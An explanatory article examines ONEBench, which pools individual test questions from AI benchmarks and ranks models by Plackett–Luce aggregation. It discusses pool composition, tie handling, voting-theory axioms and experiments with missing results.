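# ONEBench: ranking AI models from a shared pool of individual test questions

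## What ONEBench is and what its pool contains

ONEBench (OpeN-Ended Benchmarking) is a method for testing AI models. It splits existing test sets into single questions, keeps them in one growing pool, and ranks models on whichever part of the pool a user selects. The usual way to compare models is with a benchmark, a fixed list of test items that every model works through under the same conditions. A sample is one such item together with its reference answer. A metric turns a model's reply into a measurement, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a number for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. A model's score is the average of its measurements, and a leaderboard is a table of models sorted by score.

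A score of this kind covers only what the makers of the test set chose to ask. Someone who needs a model for contract law or circuit diagrams may find no benchmark for that subject, even though suitable questions are spread across a dozen existing ones. Fixed test sets can also become saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of whether models produce toxic text. By 2023 several versions of GPT had become indistinguishable on it, yet researchers were still using it after 2024. Saturation can come quickly. MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than its predecessor MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but a substantial share of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions that Jiang and colleagues examined were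 already easy for 72 models from after June 2024. The other common failure is contamination, in which test questions leak into training data and a model scores well because it has seen the answers. Nobody can tell from the average alone which of these has happened, or whether the models have simply improved.

ONEBench is the work of Adhiraj Ghosh, Sebastian Dziadzio, Ameya Prabhu, Vishaal Udandarao, Samuel Albanie and Matthias Bethge. They posted a preprint in December 2024, revised it in June 2025, and published it as *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2025) at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna in July 2025. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists what appears to be the same work by the same six people as *Democratizing Evaluation with Infinity-Benchmarks* (2025).

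### How the pool stores samples and results

ONEBench stores samples in one table and models in another, with a relational store linking the two. Each sample includes a question or image prompt, a reference answer and any metadata that came with it, such as the subject. The relational store holds a sample ranking for each sample, which orders the models measured on that sample and allows ties. The pool grows when someone inserts a sample, a model or a measurement.

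One of the paper's example questions is about the flu in 2010. The sample table stores it with its reference answer. If models A and C answer it correctly and B and D answer it wrongly, the sample ranking in the paper's notation has two parts, the order σ = (A, C, B, D) and the relations between neighbours π = (∼, ≻, ∼), where ≻ means "did better than" and ∼ means "no difference". Together they give A ∼ C ≻ B ∼ D. For m measured models, π always has m − 1 entries. A fifth model, E, may already be in the model table, but it has no place in this ranking until someone tests it on this question. If E later answers correctly, it ranks level with A and C, and nobody has to run the other four models again.

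Pooling creates two difficulties. The first is heterogeneity, meaning that the measurements use different metrics. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, a translation gets a BLEU score for its overlap with a reference, and a user's vote between two replies has no score. The average of a BLEU score of 0.3 and a 1 for a correct answer has no clear meaning. ONEBench therefore keeps only the ranking of the models on each sample and combines these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a probability model of rankings that gives each AI model one positive number for its strength.

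The other difficulty is incompleteness, meaning that different models have answered different samples. Averaging the available results would favour models tested on easier questions. Ghosh and colleagues report that their rankings change little even with about 95% of the measurements missing.

Four of the six researchers behind ONEBench had already built growing pools of test samples for image classification. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) raised the concern that repeated testing on one benchmark lets algorithms exploit its quirks. It introduced Lifelong-CIFAR10, with 1.69 million samples from 31 domains, and Lifelong-ImageNet, with 1.98 million from 43. Every result was either right or wrong, because the task was always to name what an image showed. The paper's method for reducing the computation needed for testing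 relied on such results and on a complete table of them, which becomes hard to maintain once models and samples arrive at different times. ONEBench requires neither right-or-wrong results nor a complete table.

### The two pools

Ghosh and colleagues built two pools, ONEBench-LLM for language models and ONEBench-LMM for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The sample counts below are approximate because they are sums over the paper's lists of datasets.

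| | ONEBench-LLM | ONEBench-LMM |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets with scores | 13 | 35 |
| Scored samples | about 35,000 | about 541,000 |
| Largest scored test set | MMLU, 13,800 | VQAv2, 214,000 |
| Comparisons of two replies | 51,000 (Chatbot Arena) | 9,000 (WildVision Arena) and 610,000 (judged by an AI model) |
| Models | 100 from Open LLM Leaderboard, 79 from HELM | 25 from VHELM, 14 from LMMs-Eval |

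The scored language samples come from two leaderboards. HELM runs open and closed models through a common set of tests, and the Open LLM Leaderboard did the same for openly available models. Chatbot Arena adds votes from users who typed a prompt, saw replies from two models and picked the better one. The team took all 79 models from HELM version 1.9.0. The Open LLM Leaderboard had far more entries, many of them poorly documented, so the team kept only the 100 most downloaded. These include GPT-2, released in 2019, and a Llama variant with 68 million parameters, as well as Llama 3 70B. The newest systems in the pools are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rankings are now out of date.

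The pool's results are incomplete because its source leaderboards share only some test sets and models. MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are the only scored test sets that both language leaderboards supply. Only HELM supplies the medical questions of MedQA, and only the Open LLM Leaderboard supplies the common-sense questions of HellaSwag. A few models, including Phi-2 and Llama 3 70B, appear in both language lists. The two vision lists, which contain 14 and 25 models, have five in common.

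The ONEBench paper calls all this a prototype and leaves adding every existing benchmark to future work. The project page describes the pool as "ever-expanding" but shows no running leaderboard and no samples added since publication.

The pool's makeup matters because its sources contribute very different numbers of samples. If every sample counts once, Chatbot Arena supplies 51,000 of the roughly 86,000 entries in ONEBench-LLM, or 59%. MMLU and HellaSwag make up two thirds of the rest. LegalBench and MedQA, the dedicated tests for law and medicine, contribute 1,000 questions each, a little over 1% of the pool, though MMLU also has some questions in both fields. In ONEBench-LMM, 40% of the scored samples come from VQAv2, a set of short questions about images. MMMU, which has university-level problems in many disciplines, contributes 900, or one for about every 238 VQAv2 questions.

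The pool also includes 610,000 comparisons that Prometheus-2, a language model trained to grade other models' replies, made on material from LMMs-Eval. These outnumber all the scored vision samples combined. Since the paper lists ONEBench-LMM at under a million samples, many of these comparisons presumably share a prompt.

A source's weight can also be measured by how many pairs of models it orders. A Chatbot Arena vote orders one pair, while an MMLU question that 60 out of 100 models get right orders 60 × 40 = 2,400. Because ONEBench uses a pairwise version of the Plackett–Luce model, exam questions may influence the language ranking far more than their share of the samples suggests. By either measure, the weights result from how large earlier researchers made their test sets and how many models they ran, not from a choice made for the combined ranking.

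### Whether pooling delivers what its authors claim

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a pool lets people reuse questions for purposes the question writers never had in mind, and that it reduces the bias that arises when a single test-maker selects the questions. They add that users can remove contaminated questions one at a time, and that groups outside well-funded institutions can contribute their own.

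A separate project, BenchHub, provides good support for reusing test questions. It pools 839,000 samples from 54 benchmarks in ten languages and labels each by subject, skill and cultural focus. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026), the paper that presents BenchHub, reports that 65.1% of the English samples fall outside the subject area their benchmark's makers advertised. For example, NQ-open, a general question-answering set, includes questions about Indian currency, and some ToolBench items require knowledge of old NBA rosters. A user who chooses benchmarks by name would never find these. The labels come from a language model that assigns the right subject about 87% of the time, so mislabelling will account for some of the 65.1%, but hardly most of it.

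The BenchHub results are less favourable to pooling when it comes to bias. The team drew test sets of 1,000 questions from their pool, 100 times for each of four recipes: at random, evenly by subject, in the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, and in the mix of MixEval, a benchmark modelled on real user queries. They then ranked 15 open-weight models on each set. A model's accuracy differed between recipes by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. In 53.3% of the English comparisons between two recipes for the same model, the distribution of its ranks differed significantly. With 100 draws per recipe, a statistical test will detect quite small shifts, and the BenchHub team acknowledge that the broad order of a leaderboard can stay the same despite them. Close competitors do change places, though, and 29.5% of all model pairs swapped order between science questions and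 questions on art and sports.

So a pool replaces one test-maker's selection with a mixture, which also affects the ranking. A related worry is that a single ranking hides important differences. Ghosh and colleagues respond that users can retrieve the samples on one topic, through semantic search and metadata, and rank models on those. This helps users who have a topic in mind, but it doesn't rebalance the overall ranking, which would require someone to decide how much VQAv2 and MMMU should count.

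When results exist for each sample, users can delete a leaked question and recompute the ranking. With only a published average, they would have to keep or drop the whole test set. But someone must first find out which questions leaked, and pooling does not help with that. Any leaked samples in a source benchmark carry over into the pool, as the BenchHub team acknowledge of their own pool. Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a changing pool is harder to train on than a fixed leaderboard. This is true of new samples, but MMLU and GSM8K date from 2021, and a developer could include all of ONEBench-LLM in a training run with negligible extra compute.

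Releasing samples together with models' answers might make leaks worse. Jiang and colleagues respond that secrecy about which questions exist and who has used them makes leaks harder to prevent and detect. If a question is known, developers can filter it out of their training data, and outsiders can check models' answers to it for signs of memorising. Jiang and colleagues also accept held-out questions, access for verified users only, and release after an embargo. These safeguards would suit new additions to a pool like ONEBench better than its present contents, which have been public for years.

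Wider participation is planned but has not happened yet. Everything in the two pools comes from established leaderboards and arenas, or from an AI judge's comparisons on their material. Ghosh and colleagues object that standard image benchmarks draw on sites such as Flickr, whose pictures are predominantly Western, but one of the larger sets in ONEBench-LMM is Flickr30k, with 31,000 samples. Licensing is also a practical obstacle, since Ghosh and colleagues list the licence as unknown for seven of the 48 scored test sets.

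Because the pool grows, two people who run the same test a year apart may be testing different things, which is not a problem with fixed benchmarks. The authors reply that every sample has a unique identifier and the search is deterministic, so anyone can reproduce a result from a list of the samples behind it. This works if people publish the list and not just the query, since the same query will return different samples once the pool has grown. Because the ranking is computed from measurements, a reader would also need a record of which models had results on which of the listed samples at the time.

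Such records are scarce. To build ONEBench-LMM, Ghosh and colleagues relied on sample-level logs sent by a maintainer of LMMs-Eval and on early access to arena votes from another researcher. Jiang and colleagues want such data to be published routinely whenever an evaluation is reported. Their own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, in a common format that also records the exact input each model received. If every model had answered every item once, there would be some 71 million responses, so the archive is at most about 15% full. ONEBench's ranking method has to handle missing responses of this kind.

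Item-level records also help identify faulty questions. For MMLU items, Jiang and colleagues computed the correlation, across 66 models, between success on one question and the total score on all the others. The correlation for one question was 0.84, meaning that strong models tended to get it right and weak ones tended to get it wrong. For other questions it was near zero or negative, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In ONEBench, a question with a wrong answer in the key produces a sample ranking with some of the better models at the bottom. A few such questions will hardly matter among tens of thousands of samples, but they have a larger effect when a user ranks models on a hundred samples about one narrow topic.

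## How results in different metrics become one ranking

ONEBench combines exam answers, translation scores and users' votes by keeping only the order of the models on each sample. If model A gets a BLEU score of 0.31 and model B gets 0.30, ONEBench records only that A did better than B, just as it would if A answered a question correctly and B didn't. Ghosh and colleagues frame this using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Each sample is a voter, the models are the candidates, and the sample's ranking of the models is the ballot.

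### What a ranking keeps and what it loses

ONEBench converts results to rankings partly because equal scores need not mean equal quality, even within one metric. A BLEU score of 0.3, for example, may be excellent for one sentence and poor for another. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that the test with the widest spread of scores can dominate an average across tests, and that such an average rewards progress most where progress is easiest. Using only the order of results removes the differences in scale.

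The order of models also tends to change less than their accuracies do when the test set changes. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that models kept their order on a dataset built to contrast with ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. They ordered the models by overall performance on a whole test set, so their finding supports trusting orders more than scores, but not ranking the models on each sample before combining the results.

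Converting scores to orders discards information, which the ONEBench paper acknowledges by citing the data processing inequality. According to this theorem, no estimate made from processed data can beat the best estimate from the original data. Ghosh and colleagues argue that orders can still work better in practice because the original scores are often badly calibrated.

Converting scores to rankings discards the size of the gap between two models, so a narrow win counts the same as a large one. It also discards how well the models did in absolute terms. A question every model gets right and one every model gets wrong both produce a tie among all the models. If the best model for medical questions gets 40% of them right and its rivals get 30%, the ranking is the same as it would be at 95% and 85%, so the top-ranked model may still not be good enough for the job.

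Numeric metrics also gain influence over the combined ranking because they can order more pairs of models. If all 79 HELM models receive different scores on one translation, that sample's ranking orders 3,081 pairs, while a right-or-wrong question can order at most 1,560. Some of the 3,081 orderings will rest on BLEU differences too small to matter.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model treats a sample ranking as a series of draws, in which γ stands for the strength of each AI model. The draw for first place picks one of the models measured on the sample, with probability proportional to strength. The draw for second place picks from the remaining models in the same way, and so on down. The probability that m models finish in the order 1, 2, …, m is therefore

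P = γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₘ) × γ₂/(γ₂ + … + γₘ) × … × γₘ₋₁/(γₘ₋₁ + γₘ)

If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order A ≻ B ≻ C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

ONEBench estimates each model's strength by maximum likelihood. It treats the samples as statistically independent, so the probability of all the results together is the product of the probabilities of the individual sample rankings. It then finds the strengths that maximize this product and sorts the models by strength to produce the final ranking. The method assumes that a model has the same strength on every sample, whether the sample asks for a sum or a translation, and most disputes about the method concern this assumption.

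Only the ratios between strengths matter, because doubling every γ leaves every fraction in the formula unchanged. The ONEBench paper describes its scores as fixed up to an additive constant and sets a baseline model's score to zero. This description fits the logarithm of the strength, u = ln γ, which the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) uses to write the Plackett–Luce model. Adding a constant to every u multiplies every γ by the same factor, so the fractions stay the same, and a baseline score of zero corresponds to a strength of 1. The description doesn't fit γ itself, because adding a constant to every γ would change the ratios and a model of strength zero could never win. The log scale is also the one on which the likelihood has the single peak that the ONEBench paper relies on for a unique answer.

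Ghosh and colleagues suggest a random guesser as a possible baseline. A positive score would then mean that a model beats guessing more often than not, which would recover a little of the information about absolute performance that ranking discards. However, their published lists of models don't include a random guesser.

### Rank breaking and ties

In practice, ONEBench fits pairs of models instead of whole rankings, which makes the computation much faster. Rank breaking splits A ≻ B ≻ C into three results: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. For two models, the Plackett–Luce formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). The pairwise fit multiplies these probabilities as if the three results were independent, although they all come from one sample. If A, B and C have strengths γ of 3, 2 and 1, the pairwise fit gives the order A ≻ B ≻ C a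 value of 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.30, while the full formula gives 0.33.

A pairwise fit that uses every pair is a Bradley–Terry fit. Ghosh and colleagues call their version "partial" rank breaking, which uses only some of the pairs, but they don't say which. They also compare their method with a Bradley–Terry ranking, so any difference between the two must come from the choice of pairs, the handling of ties or the fitting procedure.

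Ties matter because right-or-wrong results produce many of them. When 100 models answer a question, at least 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs tie, however many models get it right. If 90 get it right, 4,050 pairs tie. The sample rankings record these ties, but the likelihood formula in the ONEBench paper has no term for them, and the paper doesn't make clear how the fit handles them.

The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. Another is to count each tie as half a win for both sides. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by votes on their answers about scientific literature, does this by duplicating all votes and giving each model half of the tied ones. Statisticians have also extended the Plackett–Luce model with extra parameters for how often ties occur.

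How the fit treats ties can greatly change a model's estimated chance of beating another. Suppose models A and B have the same result on 990 of 1,000 questions, only A is right on seven, and only B is right on three. From these results alone, A's estimated chance of beating B is 70% if the fit drops ties and 50.2% if it counts each tie as half a win for each model.

With half-wins, a Bradley–Terry fit also ranks models exactly by accuracy if every model has answered every right-or-wrong question. Among m models, a right answer is worth m/2 more wins than a wrong one, however hard the question. When every pair has met equally often, the fit sorts models by total wins, and so by accuracy. Dropping ties can make the two orders differ. For example, if A is right on questions 1 and 2, B on questions 1 and 3, and C only on question 3, then A and B have the same accuracy. But B ranks higher because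 it never loses to C, whereas A does on question 3.

### A worked example

Four samples are enough to show the method at work. This version keeps every pair and drops ties.

| Sample | Result | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exam question | A and B right, C wrong | A over C, B over C |
| 2. Translation | A above B above C | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| 3. User's vote | B preferred to A | B over A |
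| 4. Exam question | C right, A wrong, B not tested | C over A |

After the first three samples, C has four defeats and no wins. Lowering C's strength always makes these defeats more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as C's strength approaches zero, and no best value exists. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that a finite best fit exists only if, within every group of models linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from each model to every other. Sample 4 completes the chain, because C now beats A, and A beats B.

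At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A met B twice and C three times, and won three of those five meetings. B met each rival twice and also won three times, while C won once. Setting C's strength to 1 gives about 3.23 for A and 5.88 for B, or 1.17 and 1.77 on the log scale.

B therefore leads, with an estimated 65% chance of beating A, although each has beaten the other once. The lead comes entirely from their results against C, which B beat twice without a loss and A beat twice but lost to once. Counting the tie on sample 1 as half a win each for A and B narrows the gap to 3.41 for A and 5.26 for B.

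### What counts as an irrelevant alternative

Ghosh and colleagues claim that the Plackett–Luce model is procedurally fair, meaning that it is anonymous, neutral and independent of irrelevant alternatives. Anonymity means that the order of the samples does not affect the ranking and no sample has a special status. Neutrality means that the names of the models do not affect the ranking. The Plackett–Luce model has both properties, but so does an ordinary average. Anonymity also does not give samples equal influence, because some samples order more pairs of models than others.

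Independence from irrelevant alternatives holds here in only one of its two senses. The ONEBench paper relies on Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative chance of choosing one item over another does not depend on what else is available. If the strengths are fixed at their values from the example, B is 1.82 times as likely as A to take first place on a sample, whether or not C takes part.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name concerns the final ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, if two models' order on each task stays the same, adding or removing other models must not change their overall order. The worked example fails this condition. Removing C leaves A and B tied with one win each, so B loses its lead even though no result between A and B has changed. The "provable robustness to irrelevant alternatives" that Ghosh and colleagues list among their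 method's benefits is therefore true only in Luce's sense.

A defender of ONEBench can reply that C is relevant. If each model really has a single strength, its results against C are evidence about that strength, just as two chess players' records against other opponents help predict a game between them. Two results between A and B are very little evidence, and ignoring the other five would waste information. With plenty of data, the direct and indirect evidence would agree, and removing C would hardly matter.

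This reply is good as long as the statistical model holds. But A lost to C on a sample that B was never tested on. If B would have failed it too, A ranks below B only because A was tested on that sample. One could check how much this matters by removing whole AI models from the pool, refitting, and seeing whether the rest keep their order. The paper's experiments remove random samples and random measurements instead.

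There is some evidence that adding models can affect rankings in practice. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes "strategic nomination", in which someone submits extra models to an arena that ranks by Bradley–Terry, and reports that its attacks greatly improve the rankings of many models. ONEBench's pairwise fit is in the same family as Bradley–Terry, and users can contribute new measurements.

### Two axioms that fail

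Noothigattu and colleagues studied which voting axioms hold when someone fits a statistical model of this kind to pairwise results. They found that if one AI model beats another head to head, and also has more wins and fewer losses against every third model, it will not rank lower. An extra win never hurts the winner or helps the loser. But they also proved that pairwise majority consistency and separability fail for a broad class of these statistical models, including Bradley–Terry, on which ONEBench's pairwise fit is built.

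Pairwise majority consistency requires the final ranking to match the order of the head-to-head majorities whenever they form a clear one. In the counterexample, X beats both Y and Z by 3–2, while Y beats Z by 10–1. The majorities put X first, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts Y first because its large win over Z outweighs its narrow loss to X. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew win rates for three alternatives uniformly at random, always with a clear majority order, Bradley–Terry departed from that order in 16.6% of cases. Real benchmarks don't produce win rates this way, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ONEBench. Still, a ranking like the one in the counterexample would surprise a user who expects the model most likely to give the better answer to come first.

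Separability requires that if X ranks above Z in two datasets, it also ranks above Z when they are merged. Suppose X beats Z 6–4 in both datasets, Z beats Y 100–1 in the first, and Y beats X 100–1 in the second. X ranks above Z in each dataset, but below Z in the merged data, because Z's wins over Y and Y's wins over X outweigh the direct results between X and Z. In ONEBench, a model could rank above a rival on law and on medicine but below it on the two combined.

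Ghosh and colleagues tested separability on each of their four source leaderboards and on synthetic data. In each of five runs, they randomly split the samples in half and ranked the models on each half and on the full set. Whenever two models were in the same order in both halves, they were also in that order in the full set.

This is a lenient test because random halves of one leaderboard contain much the same mix of questions and the same models, while the counterexample depends on two datasets with very different patterns of wins. ONEBench is meant to merge results from different sources, so splitting the data by test set or source would have been more informative. The paper reports no comparable test of majority consistency.

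### Whether there is a true order to recover

How much these failures matter depends on what the ranking is for. Ghosh and colleagues assume that a true order exists and that each sample is a noisy measurement of it. In a footnote, they distinguish this from Zhang and Hardt's treatment of aggregation as a vote. On the voting view, the better model can differ from task to task even without noise, and the rule has to resolve these differences.

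Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the models on each task. With at least three models and three tasks, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings, rank one model above another whenever every task does, prevent any one task from dictating the result, and keep the order of two models independent of the others. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine tasks. Four rank three models K ≻ L ≻ M, three rank them L ≻ M ≻ K, and two rank them M ≻ K ≻ L. If beating one model on one task counts as a win, K and L tie with ten wins each. Adding a fourth model that loses to L on all nine tasks but to K on only six moves L ahead of K, although the order of K and L is unchanged on every task.

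Zhang and Hardt devised this example for the win rate, which HELM used to rank models by how often they placed above a randomly chosen opponent. The example applies equally to a Bradley–Terry fit on all pairs, because that fit also ranks models by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

They then looked for the effect in eleven existing benchmarks. In each, they took the top fifth of the models and used an algorithm to search the rest for additions that would change their order as much as possible. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the maximum possible distance. These are worst cases. Seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the maximum distance was two places.

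Overall rankings also tended to be more fragile when the tasks' own rankings differed more, with a correlation of 0.61 or 0.50 depending on how changes in the ranking were measured. This is a concern for ONEBench, which draws on many fields in order to be diverse.

A single strength score per model can also hide what the disagreement is about. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, people hold ten different orders, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce identical pairwise results, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a to f for both. In the first population, this puts the favourite of 40% of people last. If each question is treated as a voter, the same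 could happen in a pool where 60% of the questions are mathematics and 40% are translation.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different kind of overall ranking. If a model is outside the top k, the share of voters who prefer it to every model in the top k cannot be much more than 1/k. Under the strict form of this rule, f would have to be in the top three for the divided population. ONEBench doesn't change the overall ranking, but lets users fit a separate ranking to the samples on a single topic. The separate ranking still assumes that each model has one level of strength, but only within that topic, where the assumption is easier to believe.

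## How far the ranking can be trusted when results are missing

Ghosh and colleagues tested ONEBench's ranking on their four source leaderboards with no results removed, which gives a baseline for judging how much missing results harm it. For each leaderboard, they built a reference ranking by ordering the models by average score, and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely other rankings matched it. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for no association to −1 for reversed ones. At τ = 0.88, two rankings put 6% of pairs in opposite orders.

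### Agreement with average scores

The team compared ONEBench with four other methods. Elo, the chess rating system, adjusts both models' ratings after each comparison. LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons together. The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on a sample. The Dowdall system gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on.

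| Kendall's τ with the reference ranking | Elo | LMArena | Borda | Dowdall | ONEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VHELM | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

ONEBench ranks first or ties for first on all four. On HELM, it reverses the order of about 185 of the 3,081 pairs of models. On LMMs-Eval, which has only 14 models, it reverses about 16 of 91 pairs, while LMArena's method reverses about 26. Elo's result depends on the order in which it processes the matches. Over three runs, its τ on HELM varied by ±0.13, while the other methods' τ barely changed.

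Ghosh and colleagues attribute ONEBench's lead to avoiding Elo's assumptions, which they think don't suit AI models. That can't explain its lead over LMArena's method, because ONEBench's pairwise fit uses the same formula for the chance of a win. They also say Borda and Dowdall do poorly on the two vision leaderboards because both methods award fixed points for each rank and ignore uncertainty. Gaps in the data may be a simpler cause, since the paper describes these two leaderboards as the more incomplete ones. A Borda total grows with every sample on which a model has a result, so without a correction, which the paper doesn't mention, a weak model with many results can overtake a strong one with few.

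### The circular yardstick

The larger difficulty is the reference ranking. Ghosh and colleagues call their procedure for producing it "suboptimal" and propose to replace it with their own method, but they use it here because real data offer no other ground truth. Measured against this reference, the plain average would score a perfect 1. If ONEBench improves on the average, it must sometimes disagree with it, and τ counts each disagreement as an error. A high τ therefore shows agreement with current practice, but a low one, such as 0.64 on LMMs-Eval, doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

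The average also has a weakness when the metrics differ, because one very bad model can change how much a test counts in the comparison of two good ones. To combine the metrics, the team rescaled numeric scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Suppose the scores for an image caption run from 0.2 to 0.4. A lead of 0.1 then covers half the scale. If another model is added and scores 0, the same lead covers only a quarter of it.

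On right-or-wrong questions, close agreement with the average follows from arithmetic, because the pairwise fit orders models exactly by accuracy when every model has answered every question and each tie counts as half a win. If k of m models get a question right, each of them beats the m − k others and ties with k − 1, for (m − k) + (k − 1)/2 wins. Each model that gets it wrong only ties with the other m − k − 1 that do, for (m − k − 1)/2 wins. The difference is m/2 whatever k is, so a model with more right answers always has more wins. The fit keeps this order because the model with the higher γ in any pair has a better chance against every third model and a more than even chance against the other, so it must have more wins. The Borda count, with half points for ties, gives the same order because it adds up the wins.

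All six test sets on the Open LLM Leaderboard score answers as right or wrong, so the 0.99 there is weak evidence for ONEBench. Every method except Elo reaches at least 0.95. The remaining differences probably come from how the methods treat ties and weight questions. For example, an average over test sets gives the 817 questions of TruthfulQA as much total weight as the 13,800 of MMLU.

### How many samples a ranking needs

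With incomplete results, the models form a comparison graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. There is a unique best fit only if a chain of arrows leads from every model to every other, as the four-sample example showed. These chains are enough for a ranking to exist, but the ranking will be very imprecise if it depends on one or two comparisons.

Ghosh and colleagues cite results on how much data is needed for precise estimates. If each sample ranks k out of M models, chosen uniformly at random, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to M/k, and growth in proportion to (M log M)/k is enough. For 100 models and samples that rank ten of them, these expressions come to 10 and about 46. These figures leave out the constants, so they are not the number of questions needed. Intuitively, the logarithm arises because random draws repeat some models and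 miss others. Covering all 100 models therefore usually takes more than the ten samples that would be enough if each model appeared exactly once.

The guarantee depends on the random choice, which very probably yields an expander graph, a network with relatively few links but no bottlenecks, so every group of models has many comparisons with models outside it. ONEBench's vision pool is less evenly connected because VHELM and LMMs-Eval share only five models. Comparisons between the two leaderboards' groups of models depend mainly on those five and on the ten test sets that both leaderboards supply. If the leaderboards ran a shared model with different prompts, the resulting error would affect comparisons between the groups.

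### Removing results at random

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on sparse data by deleting results and ranking the models again. In one experiment they removed whole samples, and in the other they removed individual measurements, so that each sample kept results for only some models. They increased the share removed from 0% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, then to 99% in steps of one. In both experiments, ONEBench's agreement with the reference ranking stayed roughly level until about 95% of the data was gone, and it was generally higher than that of Elo and LMArena.

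This is the basis for the claim that ONEBench can cut evaluation costs by a factor of up to 20. If 5% of the samples give nearly the same ranking, a developer can run a new model on one question in twenty. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 5% is still about 1,400 questions, enough to estimate a model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. A plain average over those questions should also give nearly the same ranking, but the removal experiments don't test this.

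Removing individual results is a harder test, because comparing two models on a question requires both of their results. With 95% of results removed, about one pair in 400 remains. For 100 models, that still leaves around 12 pairs per question, or about 350,000 across the leaderboard, though many are ties. LMMs-Eval has so few models that only about 15% of its questions would keep two or more results.

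Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) make the missing comparison with the plain average in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They took seven benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and used earlier results from 30 models to select 10% of the questions in each. From those questions, they tried to predict how the remaining models would rank on the full benchmark. On questions chosen by their preferred method, the plain average reached a τ of 0.825, kernel ridge regression (which also learns from combinations of answers) 0.822, and Plackett–Luce 0.806. On questions chosen by a random search, kernel ridge regression reached 0.779, the plain average 0.760, and Plackett–Luce 0.735.

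However, every model in Bowyer and colleagues' test had answered every selected question, and they write that Plackett–Luce has little to add when there are no missing results to reconstruct. They also judged methods against the full average, which favours methods close to it. The gap arises because their version of Plackett–Luce counts a win only when one model is right and another wrong, which drops ties. If each tie had counted as half a win, the method would have reproduced the plain mean's order exactly, as the derivation above shows.

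Their setting corresponds to removing whole samples, which is the case behind the 20-fold saving. That saving comes from using fewer questions, and ranking by the plain mean can achieve it too. Plackett–Luce can only have an advantage over the mean when different models have answered different questions.

### A simulation with a known order

Ghosh and colleagues avoided a circular standard of comparison by running a simulation in which they set the true order themselves. They created 100 artificial systems and 1,000 measurements. On each measurement, system number n scored φ × n plus random noise, where φ sets how far apart the systems are. For one third of the measurements they recorded the scores, for another third only whether each score passed a random threshold, and for the final third which of two systems scored higher.

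With φ at 0.1, the better of two neighbouring systems wins only 52.5% of the time. ONEBench recovered the order with a τ of 0.99 when half the data was missing, 0.95 when 95% was missing and 0.89 when 99% was missing. LMArena's method reached 0.92, 0.88 and 0.83 at the same levels. With φ at 0.01, the best system beats the worst only 73% of the time, yet ONEBench reached a τ of 0.92 on complete data, against 0.88 for LMArena and 0.28 for Elo.

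The noise came from a Gumbel distribution, which matches the method's assumptions. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, use the same kind of simulation and point out that the difference between two such scores follows a logistic distribution. The chance that system a beats system b is then e^(φa)/(e^(φa) + e^(φb)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths e^(φa) and e^(φb). Rankings of more than two systems follow the Plackett–Luce model. The simulation therefore shows that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions are true, but it doesn't test systems whose relative strength varies by subject, such as one that is good at mathematics and bad at law.

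### Gaps that are not random

In both the simulation and the removal experiments, results went missing at random, but real gaps have causes. Himmi and colleagues list the cost of running systems, private models that outsiders can't test, limits on computing power and incomplete datasets. The research group Epoch AI tests the most advanced models first, and its coverage of smaller models is "spottier", according to a comment under its post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Developers can also choose to publish the results that make their models look good.

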